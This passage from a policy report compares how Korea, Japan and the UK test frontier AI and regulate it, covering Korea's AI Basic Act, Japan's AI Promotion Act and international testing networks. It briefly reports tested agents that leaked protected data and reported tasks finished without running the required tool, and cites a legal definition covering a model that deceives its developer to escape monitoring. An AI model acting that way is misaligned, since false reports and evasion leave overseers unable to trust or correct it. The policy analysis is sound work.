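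The testers gave the agents normal instructions and assessed how well each agent did the job and how safely it handled data. In many cases, agents that performed well still looked up, passed on or disclosed information they should have protected. Some agents also reported a task as finished when they had not run the tool it required.

This evidence is useful to a company deciding how much access to give an agent. But the institutes labelled the models A, B, C and so on, so a buyer cannot tell which ones to avoid and the developers face little public pressure to improve them. Kim, the director, has promised to publish as much as possible from now on unless the company objects, so a developer can still keep a bad result from being published.

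K-AISI may get more help from developers. The Korean government signed agreements with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and with Anthropic in June, and K-AISI signed one with OpenAI the same month. Under the OpenAI agreement, the two sides will share test methods for high-risk fields and use K-AISI's Korean-language data to test for safety and false answers. The Anthropic agreement covers red-teaming of agents and the risk of misuse in Korean.

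By early August, none of this had led to a test before release. When Money Today asked MSIT whether it would introduce one, the ministry didn't answer the question. It said that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models and that Korea had done so with Kanana. It also said the UK had only two such projects, both joint with the United States. That count seems too low, since the same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model.

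### Joint tests and a change of name

Small institutes can also pool their work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Japan helped lead its testing work from the start, together with Singapore, the UK and the United States, according to slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute.

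The first joint test used Meta's Llama 3 and two testing tools, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. It was meant to find better ways of testing. If two teams test the same model and get different scores, the difference probably comes from how they tested it. Llama 3 was also convenient because anyone could download it, so no institute had to ask Meta for special access.

The members' second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Korea took part along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France and Kenya, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model trained mainly in English to refuse dangerous requests may refuse less reliably in Korean or Swahili. Native speakers have to check that translated questions keep their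 meaning and that evaluators have understood the answers. Japan and Korea can supply this knowledge of their own languages more easily than a laboratory in San Francisco can.

The network released its reports on this test and a third, on AI agents, in Vancouver in July 2025. Each institute gained experience that would have taken more resources to get alone. But a shared method has no effect on a frontier developer until somebody applies it to the developer's latest model, and neither the network nor its members can require the developer to provide access to that model.

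In December 2025 the members agreed to rename the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" and "institutes". The United States had earlier renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. After the change of administration in Washington, the network had no settled chair for part of 2025 before the UK took over as coordinator.

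Two months before the renaming, Kim said that leading institutes were moving away from hypothetical threats from the models themselves and towards malicious use, as Yoo reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025). He also said that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy. Measurement was probably the work that every member could still support.

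The members continued to meet, and in India in February 2026 they issued a paper on what they agreed about testing and what remained open. One point of agreement, a modest one after fifteen months, was that an evaluation should have a clear purpose.

### What access makes possible in London

The UK institute also depends on developers' goodwill, but it has had far more of it than the Japanese and Korean institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK institute's staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release.

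Money Today describes one such test, in which OpenAI gave the institute a model before release and the testers had it attack a simulated company network with 32 stages. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute needed people who could build a realistic network, and enough time to repeat the attack. K-AISI could in principle run the same test after a model's release, but by then hackers could be using the model too.

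Staff and access reinforce each other, partly because a developer has more reason to share a model with testers who are likely to find problems. The UK institute has about 90 technical specialists, according to the Cabinet Office, and has hired people from Google and OpenAI. Kim considers the UK the leader in testing frontier AI and said in Kim Dong-won's *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (2026) that K-AISI had spent two years trying to catch up.

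The UK's position is less secure than it looks. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration later reversed the decision, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The British institute had three years of good relations with the developers, but a single request from the American government still interrupted its access to new models. Japan and Korea have less to offer as testers and could hardly expect better treatment.

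### Whether money is the problem

Officials in Tokyo mostly blame J-AISI's limits on a lack of resources. The economy ministry (METI) wrote in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) that weak staffing and a small budget had left the institute unable to do its job properly.

A research engineer in Tokyo, whose employer is building a frontier evaluation environment for J-AISI and the Cabinet Office, thinks more funding will change little until Japan decides which part of AI safety it wants to be good at. The engineer points to Singapore, which has concentrated on checking AI products already in use and on making their testers trustworthy. Korea has also found a regular task, testing every model in its national development competition every six months. This is one person's opinion, and the engineer works on evaluations under contract and so has an interest in how Japan spends its money,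 but also sees the institute's work more closely than most critics do.

J-AISI acknowledged in its March 2026 report that civil-service pay rules make hiring harder and that its many layers of governance make it "difficult to respond flexibly and promptly". Its partner organisations also have different rules for handling information. A larger budget might help with salaries, but it would not by itself reduce the layers of governance.

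The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has proposed a clearer goal. In *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), its digital policy group called for J-AISI to become a body that developers around the world hire to test frontier models before release, with the UK institute as the benchmark. This partly answers the engineer's complaint, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI or Anthropic would choose J-AISI when the UK institute has more testers and a longer record. Robotics might be one reason, since J-AISI already runs a working group on it. But the institute also plans to work on power grids, deepfakes, copyright, international standards and training for emerging countries, which is a lot for 30 people, or even 60.

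Korea's institute hopes to inspect AI systems for the United States and China, an ambition that depends less on competing with London. The two countries are unlikely to let each other inspect their most important systems, so both might one day need a third country to do it. Kim Myung-joo has said that Korea would volunteer, but he called this a hope for now because Korea would first need frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it.

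## December 2024 to November 2026: Korea's AI Basic Act

K-AISI has to ask developers for their models, but Korea can also impose legal duties on them. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the Act promotes the AI industry, but Article 32 covers the most capable AI systems, including those of foreign developers if the systems affect users or markets in Korea. On paper, this lets a middle power impose binding duties on American and Chinese companies. The practical effect depends on which systems meet the legal test and what MSIT can do to developers that don't comply.

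### Five years to a law

The Korean government first announced plans for an AI law in December 2019. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, recounts what followed. Members of the Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024 proposed eleven bills, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. MSIT wanted the law to include a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups protested, and in August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

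The next Assembly dropped the principle, changed the term "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI", and merged nineteen new bills into one in November 2024. On 17 December the chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee told members to pass the bill first and use amendments to deal with anything unfinished. The full Assembly approved the bill on 26 December.

The bill combined industrial support with regulation, which gave each side something to vote for. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that MSIT put speed ahead of quality. He also thinks it chose an EU-style law, with the same rules for every industry, partly to gain authority over AI before other ministries did. He accepts that MSIT was under pressure, because the Korean public and press tend to blame the government when an accident happens and no law is in place. Park has a stake here, since he advised MSIT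 in 2021 not to copy the EU and later led the drafting of proposed amendments. His point about speed is credible, though, because two successive science ministers publicly urged the Assembly to hurry.

MSIT officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That overstates the case, because the EU had adopted comparable duties in June 2024, six months before the vote in Seoul. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at MSIT, more modestly said Korea was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus".

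### Act, decree, notices and guidelines

The Act leaves most of the detail to MSIT. The law firm Baker Botts, in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, describes four levels of rules. For example, the Act's frontier provision, Article 32, creates a safety duty for systems above a certain amount of training compute. The Enforcement Decree, which is binding, sets that amount at 10^26 operations. A ministerial notice, also binding, specifies what a developer must report and when. Guidelines offer methods, forms and examples, including ways to work out a system's training compute from theory, statistics or hardware logs. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the guidelines as the best available indication of how MSIT will apply the law, even though they are not binding.

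MSIT published the draft decree on 8 September 2025 and drafts of two notices and five guidelines on 17 September, according to BKL's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025). It issued the final decree on 21 January 2026 and the guidelines on 22 January, the day the Act took effect. Seungmin Helen Lee judges that Korea's preparations during 2025 were insufficient.

The notice on frontier safety took even longer. On 24 August 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, sent MSIT comments on a draft. BSA (2026) notes that only the Act, the decree and the non-binding guidelines governed Article 32 at that time. Frontier developers had therefore been under a legal duty for seven months without binding rules on how to meet it.

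### Transparency and high-impact AI

The Act regulates AI on three tracks, each with its own trigger.

| Track | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | A product or service that uses generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance; label AI-generated output |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Use in a listed area, with a significant effect on people | Risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight, records |
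| High-performance AI (Article 32) | At least 10^26 training operations and two further conditions | Manage risks across the life cycle, respond to incidents, report to MSIT |

The transparency requirements affect by far the most companies. The US Department of Commerce advises American firms that these are likely to be their most immediate concern in Korea. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that a chatbot or game can notify users with a logo or pop-up, while a synthetic video that users can download and share needs a clearer label. Companies are exempt when the use of AI is already obvious or when they use the output only for their own work, according to the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*.

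The rules on high-impact AI depend on what a system is used for. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, transport, hiring and loan decisions, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree.

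A system in one of these areas must also have a significant effect to count as high-impact. Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* compares a hiring tool that corrects spelling mistakes in applicants' CVs with one that scores and ranks applicants. Only the second is likely to be high-impact, because it effectively decides who is rejected. A manager's signature on the final list does not change this if the manager just copies the ranking. The company makes the first assessment and should record its reasons, even if it concludes that the rules don't apply. It can ask MSIT for a ruling in difficult cases.

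Operators of high-impact AI must have a plan for managing risks and a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. They must also protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records. According to the law firm Cooley, they need only make efforts to assess the effect on people's basic rights.

These rules do little about the severe risks of frontier models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon counts as high-impact AI only if someone uses it in a listed area, such as hiring, and the operator's duties then mostly concern that use.

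### The test for high-performance AI

Article 32 is meant to fill this gap. As Kim Dong-won reported in November 2026, a system must meet all three conditions in the decree:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it may have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

Only the compute condition is numerical. The standard for advanced technology changes over time, so a model could meet it on release and arguably fail it two years later. The condition on serious effects is somewhat circular, because a developer would have to assess a system's risks to find out whether it has a duty to assess them. A developer could also accept that its model had passed 10^26 operations but dispute that the danger was broad or serious enough.

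The rules also do not make clear whether Article 32 applies to a model or to each system built on it. A single language model can be the basis for hundreds of systems, such as translation tools and chatbots. BSA wants MSIT to confirm that the article applies only to the model. This would suit its members, who might otherwise have to repeat the same work for each product, but it is also the better rule for safety, because the dangerous abilities come from the model.

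### How a model reaches 10^26

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a total for the whole of training, but readers sometimes mistake it for a speed. Performing 10^26 operations every second would take about 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the law would never apply to anyone if the threshold were a speed.

The rule of six operations per parameter and token, applied to the parameters that a model actually uses, gives:

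training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

If a model uses 400 billion parameters for every token and the developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold. The developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same model.

A model's total number of parameters is a poor guide to whether Article 32 might apply, because the calculation counts only the parameters used per token, and many large models use only some of theirs at a time. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about one twenty-eighth of the threshold.

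Korean developers have probably not reached the threshold. A company with 2,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would need almost four years of uninterrupted training to reach it. All four teams in the government's model-building programme had a model from early 2026 on Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), but a developer can make that list with far less compute than the threshold requires.

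The threshold thus spares domestic developers the burden that Seoul feared from a strict rule. For now, only foreign companies are likely to meet Korea's compute condition, so Washington could easily see the rule as a trade barrier.

MSIT's draft notice counts all computing related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). A developer may leave out operations that made no substantial contribution to the system's performance, but the draft does not define "substantial". This could matter a great deal for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. It is unclear, for example, whether a long experiment that the developer later abandoned would count.

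The draft also covers companies that modify other people's models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adapts it with another 1.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If the model also meets the other two conditions and the change is substantial, the second company takes on all the duties of Article 32, and the original developer has none. BSA objects that the second company would have to assess risks from the original training without access to the training data or test results. It proposes that each company answer only for the risks it created. Nobody would then have to assess the risks from the original training, which accounts for most of what the model can do, although the proposal seems fair to the second company. MSIT could solve this by requiring the original developer to share its test results with companies that modify the model.

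### What Article 32 requires

A developer of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life cycle. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science minister.

The duty to submit results is probably the most useful part for a middle power. Article 32 gives Korea a special claim to information from OpenAI or Google about any of their systems that meet the test, which the Frontier AI Safety Commitments did not. But developers assess their own systems and write up the results, so MSIT would need K-AISI or someone else with enough expertise to judge whether an assessment was any good.

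These duties do not include outside verification. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text (2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the titles of Articles 31 and 32 both refer to obligations. None of the three duties in Article 32 requires a developer to give K-AISI a model before release, so the institute still needs the developer's consent.

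The draft notice is strictest about incidents. A developer that learned at noon on 1 March that its AI agent had disabled part of a hospital's network would have to notify MSIT by noon on 2 March. If it did so on 2 March, it would have until 9 March to report its initial response and until 17 March to explain the cause, the extent of the damage, how it had removed any remaining danger and how it would prevent a repeat.

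BSA considers these deadlines too short. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU also allows 15 days for serious incidents with high-risk systems, but only ten when someone may have died and two for the most disruptive cases. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, allows 72 hours. Korea's first deadline is unusually tight, but a short notice that something has gone wrong takes little work, and other operators may need the warning. BSA has a stronger case on the final report, since a developer may well need more than 15 days to find out why an agent misbehaved. Requiring a preliminary explanation after 15 days and a full one later would solve most of the problem.

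BSA also criticises the draft's definition of an incident, which covers cases where a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights materialises. Korea's constitution recognises many basic rights, including privacy, property and free choice of occupation, so a company might think it had to report every inaccurate answer that affected someone. Companies might then flood MSIT with trivial reports, or look for fewer risks so that they have less to report. BSA proposes limiting reports to specific harms such as death, serious injury or major damage to property.

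A list of completed harms would leave out some of the most important warnings. California's definition, which BSA cites as a model, also covers cases where a frontier model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has died. Regulators would learn more from such a near miss than from most minor accidents.

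### Representatives, fines and the grace period

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. The rule may also apply to a company that MSIT has fined for disobeying an order. According to Cooley, the representative is legally responsible for answering the government's questions and for safety reports.

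The representative gives MSIT someone in Korea to contact and hold to account when the developer is abroad. In September 2025 the Asia Business Daily expected the rule to apply to companies such as OpenAI and Google. BSA wanted MSIT to count only revenue from Korean users and to treat the representative as a point of contact with no liability for what the company does. The first request is reasonable, because a large foreign company may have very few customers in Korea. The second would make the rule much weaker, because MSIT can already contact foreign developers directly.

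The penalties are small. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), or 0.003 per cent of the 1 trillion won in revenue that triggers the representative rule. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is almost fifty times as much. Japan's AI law, by contrast, contains no fines.

A developer that ignored Article 32 might not have to pay even this amount. Cooley lists four grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. Going by that list, MSIT could fine a developer over its safety work only after the developer disobeyed an order to correct that work.

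MSIT can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which would cost a large developer with many Korean customers far more than the fine. But suspension would also hurt Korean companies that depend on the service, and the developer could still sell the same model everywhere else. MSIT might be willing to suspend a service after a serious accident, but it seems very unlikely to suspend a leading American model over an inadequate risk assessment.

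MSIT has largely suspended fines and investigations for a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, with exceptions for serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Lee Keun-woo stresses that companies' duties still apply during this period, so a company that does nothing to comply is breaking the law.

MSIT does not appear to have named any model as high-performance AI or penalised a foreign developer under Article 32. Some American models probably exceed 10^26 operations, but MSIT would still have to decide whether they met the other conditions. Its known dealings with foreign developers consist mainly of cooperation agreements and consultation. BSA, which represents OpenAI and Microsoft among others, is a member of the expert group that MSIT set up in March 2026 to review the Act. The group's expected topics include whether compute is still the right measure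 and who should bear the duties of Article 32.

Park writes that the government has listened carefully to American companies because of the alliance with the United States, the risk of a trade dispute and Korea's need for their technology. So the companies that Article 32 is most likely to cover have a say in revising it. Consulting them is sensible, since they know the most about how frontier models work, but K-AISI would need to be able to check their claims.

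### Objections from industry and civil society

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that Korea should drop the compute threshold because compute does not reliably predict risk. It recommends that K-AISI test systems already in use in sensitive sectors, monitor failures and publish the results.

This criticism is partly right. The compute threshold can miss a dangerous model, and the decree's two further conditions don't help, because they only exempt some models above the threshold. But a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas failures in use appear only after customers, and possibly attackers, have the model. That may be too late to stop someone from using it to help develop weapons or carry out a cyberattack. Testing after release, some of which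 K-AISI already does, would be a good addition to Article 32, but it cannot replace the threshold.

Industry groups also complain that the Act does not distinguish properly between companies that develop AI and those that build it into their own services. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology trade body, told MSIT that the broad term "AI business operator" created legal uncertainty for everyone. CCIA (2025) asked for separate duties for each role and a definition of "user" limited to the final recipient of the product or service.

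MSIT tried to separate the roles in its decree and guidelines. In Park's reading, it shifted most duties to developers and distributors and treated the businesses that use their AI as people in need of protection. He thinks this is backwards, since a bank that buys an AI system often has more control over how it works in practice than the company that sold it. He compares the result to telecommunications law, which protects customers from a powerful network operator. His objection is weaker for frontier models, because a bank that rents access to one cannot see how the developer trained it and has little influence over the next version.

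Korean start-ups have complained about the burden of the Act, and many were unaware of it or unprepared. Cho Byeo-ri (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026. Of these, 212 (46 per cent) concerned transparency. Confusion persisted eight months after the Act took effect, despite detailed guidelines, though some is normal with a new law. MSIT has responded with free advice and the grace period, and in September it began revising the guidelines on high-impact AI to make the criteria more specific, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

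Article 32 causes very little of this difficulty. A start-up that builds a chatbot on an American model has to consider labels, and perhaps whether its product is high-impact, but it is very unlikely to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. The government could therefore simplify the rules that trouble small companies without weakening the one aimed at frontier developers.

Civil society groups think the Act does too little. Four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted a law closer to the EU's, with a ban on some uses of AI. In January 2026 they accused the government of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission took a similar view and objected in 2025 to proposals to postpone the Act's regulatory provisions. BSA, by contrast, asked the government in December 2025 to suspend Articles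 31 to 36, which include the duties on transparency, high-impact AI and frontier safety.

The groups have good reason to think that the protection is weak. Park, who disagrees with them about the EU model, notes that most of the Act's duties protect "users" and not everyone a system affects. If a bank buys an AI system to assess loans, the bank may count as the user, and the person whose application it rejects may not. The only duty that clearly protects such people is the impact assessment, which operators only have to make efforts to carry out. MSIT defends its approach as the minimum necessary regulation, which is consistent with its aim of promoting the industry but does not explain why a rejected applicant should have less protection than the bank.

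### The July amendments and the bills that followed

The Assembly passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. Some changes, such as the reorganisation of the presidential council on AI, applied from 22 January 2026. The rest took effect on 21 July, together with an amended decree. Some reports wrongly gave 21 July as the start of the Act itself, which had been in force for six months by then.

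The July amendments mostly promote AI. They encourage public bodies to use it and create a procedure for confirming which AI products those bodies should consider first when buying. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the government also planned to treat more groups as disadvantaged in access to AI, including jobseekers, farmers, women returning to work and employees of small firms outside the capital region. The amendments do not appear to have tightened the rules on frontier models.

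Members of the Assembly soon proposed further changes. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. Several would adjust existing duties. One would exempt simple edits such as colour correction from the labelling rules, and another would require developers to add machine-readable labels and service providers to add visible ones. A third would extend the high-impact class to AI that assigns work to employees or manages them. A bill from June would require companies to define in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

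On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and other members introduced the most important bill for frontier safety. It would allow the state to designate and manage AI models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current Act has no separate system for managing high-risk models or responding to the cyber threats they create.

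Designation could fix the main weakness of the compute threshold. If K-AISI found that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was very good at attacking power grids, the government could designate it without waiting for a larger version. But K-AISI would have to test the model first, and for an unreleased American model it would again need the developer's permission. The government would also need a penalty that a large foreign developer would take seriously. As of early August, the Assembly had not decided on any of the nine bills.

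### Who "provides" AI

In November the government said it would use the Act as the basis for other ministries' AI legislation. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential council on AI, told a meeting on 6 November that the aim was to make the rules predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, as Cho reported. Other ministries may therefore copy any gap in the Act's definitions into their own laws.

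Two speakers described such gaps at a seminar in Seoul ten days later. Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said that the Act does too little to divide responsibility between the company that develops an AI agent and the one that operates it, or to compensate people the agent harms. Because an agent can take many steps in a short time, he wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. He also warned against adding rules before assessing their likely effects.

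The lawyer Kang Ji-won focused on the word "provide". *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports her example of a bank that develops its own AI and uses it to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides its customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants that AI assessed them. An applicant who doesn't know this can hardly challenge the result. Kang said the law should rule out this argument, which she did not endorse. She also asked whether insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions other than hiring count as high-impact.

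The word "provide" could also limit Article 32. Cooley describes the Act's developers as businesses that "develop and provide AI". A frontier developer that trained a model far beyond 10^26 operations but used it only for its own research in California could argue it had provided nothing to anyone in Korea. Yet a model can escape its developer's control or be stolen before the developer puts it on sale. California's SB 53 covers such internal models, but it is less clear that Korea's Act does.

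## 2025 to 2026: Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, five months after Korea's vote. The act places one firm duty on companies, to cooperate with government policy, and sets no penalty for those that don't. Eighteen months later, the Japanese government outlined a bill to add penalties after some companies had refused to cooperate with its inquiries.

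### Why Tokyo chose promotion

Until 2025 Japan dealt with AI mainly through guidelines and laws on other subjects, such as privacy and copyright. In 2024 the government asked a group of experts whether it needed an AI law. A December 2024 draft of the experts' *Interim Report*, from the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group, cited a survey in which only 13 per cent of respondents thought they could use AI safely under existing rules, while 77 per cent thought AI needed regulation.

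The experts reviewed two sets of binding rules for large developers. The EU required developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report incidents. In the United States, an October 2023 executive order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to keep the government informed. The Japanese bill did not copy either set of rules. The experts assumed that existing laws covered many of the risks, and they wanted rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

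They also wanted any law to treat foreign and domestic companies alike. Most of the generative AI used in Japan comes from abroad, so a duty that applied only to Japanese companies would put them at a disadvantage. A duty that the government could not enforce abroad would disadvantage them in much the same way. This may have been another reason to impose few duties.

The economic motive was probably stronger. The Cabinet Office begins its overview of the Act by admitting that Japan is behind in developing and using AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* traces the law to a 2024 white paper that aimed to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". On this reading, the government left out strict rules and penalties to encourage companies to invest and experiment.

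Japan passed the Act quickly. The experts dated their final report 4 February 2025, and the cabinet sent a bill to the Diet on 28 February, according to Digital Policy Alert. The upper house passed it by a majority vote three months later, as The Japan News reported in *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The whole Act was in force by 1 September. Korea had taken five years from first announcement to vote, but its bill contained duties that people could dispute.

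### What the Act contains

The Act has only 28 articles in the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). Its principles are mostly about keeping Japan able to develop AI, making its AI industry more competitive and supporting the technology from basic research to everyday use. They also call for transparency to prevent misuse from leading to crime, leaks of personal data or copyright infringement.

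The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and with every cabinet minister as a member. The headquarters drafts the national AI Basic Plan for cabinet approval and coordinates the ministries that carry it out.

Three articles matter most to developers. Under Article 7, anyone who develops or provides AI products, or uses AI in business, "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. Article 13 directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 directs it to collect information about AI in Japan and abroad and analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed citizens' rights. The government can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures".

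The Act contains no power to compel an answer, even though that last phrase sounds broad. It also sets out no procedure for publishing findings about a named company, although providing information could include that.

The Act has no compute threshold and no separate class for frontier models. It defines AI as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, so the same few duties apply to the maker of a spam filter and the developer of a frontier model. Neither has to test a model or notify anyone before release, and neither can be fined under the Act. No article of the Act requires developers to adopt governance frameworks or make their systems fair and safe, although Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, described it as doing so.

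The Act does not mention foreign companies, but discussions in the Diet made clear that it should apply to them, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

### The Basic Plan and the guidelines

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. *Post Election Japan*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the plan as a strategy for speeding up AI adoption while maintaining trust, not as a code of rules. The Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) lists "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines) and AI for scientific research among the plan's priorities.

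The plan's main promise on advanced models was to strengthen J-AISI so that it could evaluate them technically. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has talked of an institute about as large as the British one, according to Hogan Lovells. A stronger institute would help the government understand frontier models, but the plan gave developers no new duty to let J-AISI examine their models.

On 19 December, before the cabinet had adopted the plan, Takaichi told the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, to add investment targets, legal and institutional reforms, training and a data strategy by the following summer, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper from April 2026. The government revised the plan in June 2026.

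The guidelines under Article 13 are for everyone from ministries and universities to companies and citizens. The English text (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists risks such as false answers, disinformation, bias and the use of AI in crime. For advanced systems, it refers to the Hiroshima Process. This made the Process's code of conduct part of Japanese policy but not binding, so a developer that releases a model without the outside testing the code recommends breaks no Japanese rule.

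### How guidance can put pressure on companies

A company may follow guidance because its customers expect it to, and its largest customer could be the government. Japan planned to offer Gennai, its own generative AI platform, to more than 100,000 officials from about May 2026. Hogan Lovells expects such projects to set a practical standard for suppliers. For example, a company that wants to sell a model to a ministry may have to show how it protects data and keeps logs for auditors. Once the company has prepared documents showing this, banks and hospitals can easily ask for them too.

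The law firm concludes that the main risk for a foreign company in Japan is failing to meet such expectations, not a fine. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible that expectations put pressure on companies. The pressure is strongest on suppliers that want to win government contracts or cautious business customers. A developer that can attract millions of Japanese users directly has less to lose by ignoring the expectations.

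The Cabinet Office has tried the same approach with copyright. Its *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* takes ideas from stewardship codes, sets of principles for institutional investors. A non-binding draft urged generative AI companies to disclose how they collect training data, Japan Today reported in *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. The code does not cover severe risks from frontier models.

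Herald Business argues that the light approach suits Japanese companies because their culture already emphasises safety and compliance. It also acknowledges that the Act has less influence on foreign companies than the EU's AI Act does. This is a serious weakness for frontier safety because the most important developers are foreign.

### The Grok case

The Act had its first prominent test in January 2026. Users of the social network X were using its AI tool, Grok, to make fake sexual images of real people, and several governments had begun to investigate. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X Corp to make improvements immediately. On 16 January Onoda said that the company had not responded and that the government would consider every option, including legal measures, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

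Bernama reported that if nothing improved, the government might next issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act. X could have ignored that guidance too without a penalty under the Act, although other Japanese laws might have applied. The Act did give a minister a clear reason to take up the case and criticise the company in public. But several governments were pressing X at once, so it would be hard to credit Japan with any change the company made.

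A government working group found that some companies had refused to help with inquiries under Article 16, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The group did not name the companies or identify the inquiries, so it is unclear whether X was among them.

### The proposal to add penalties

The Cabinet Office had set up this working group in October 2026 to review the law. Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and its seven members included law professors, lawyers and the head of an AI company. At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not in others. One pointed out that Article 16 was written for cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). The government might therefore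 be unable to use it when a model looks dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone, which is when information would be most useful.

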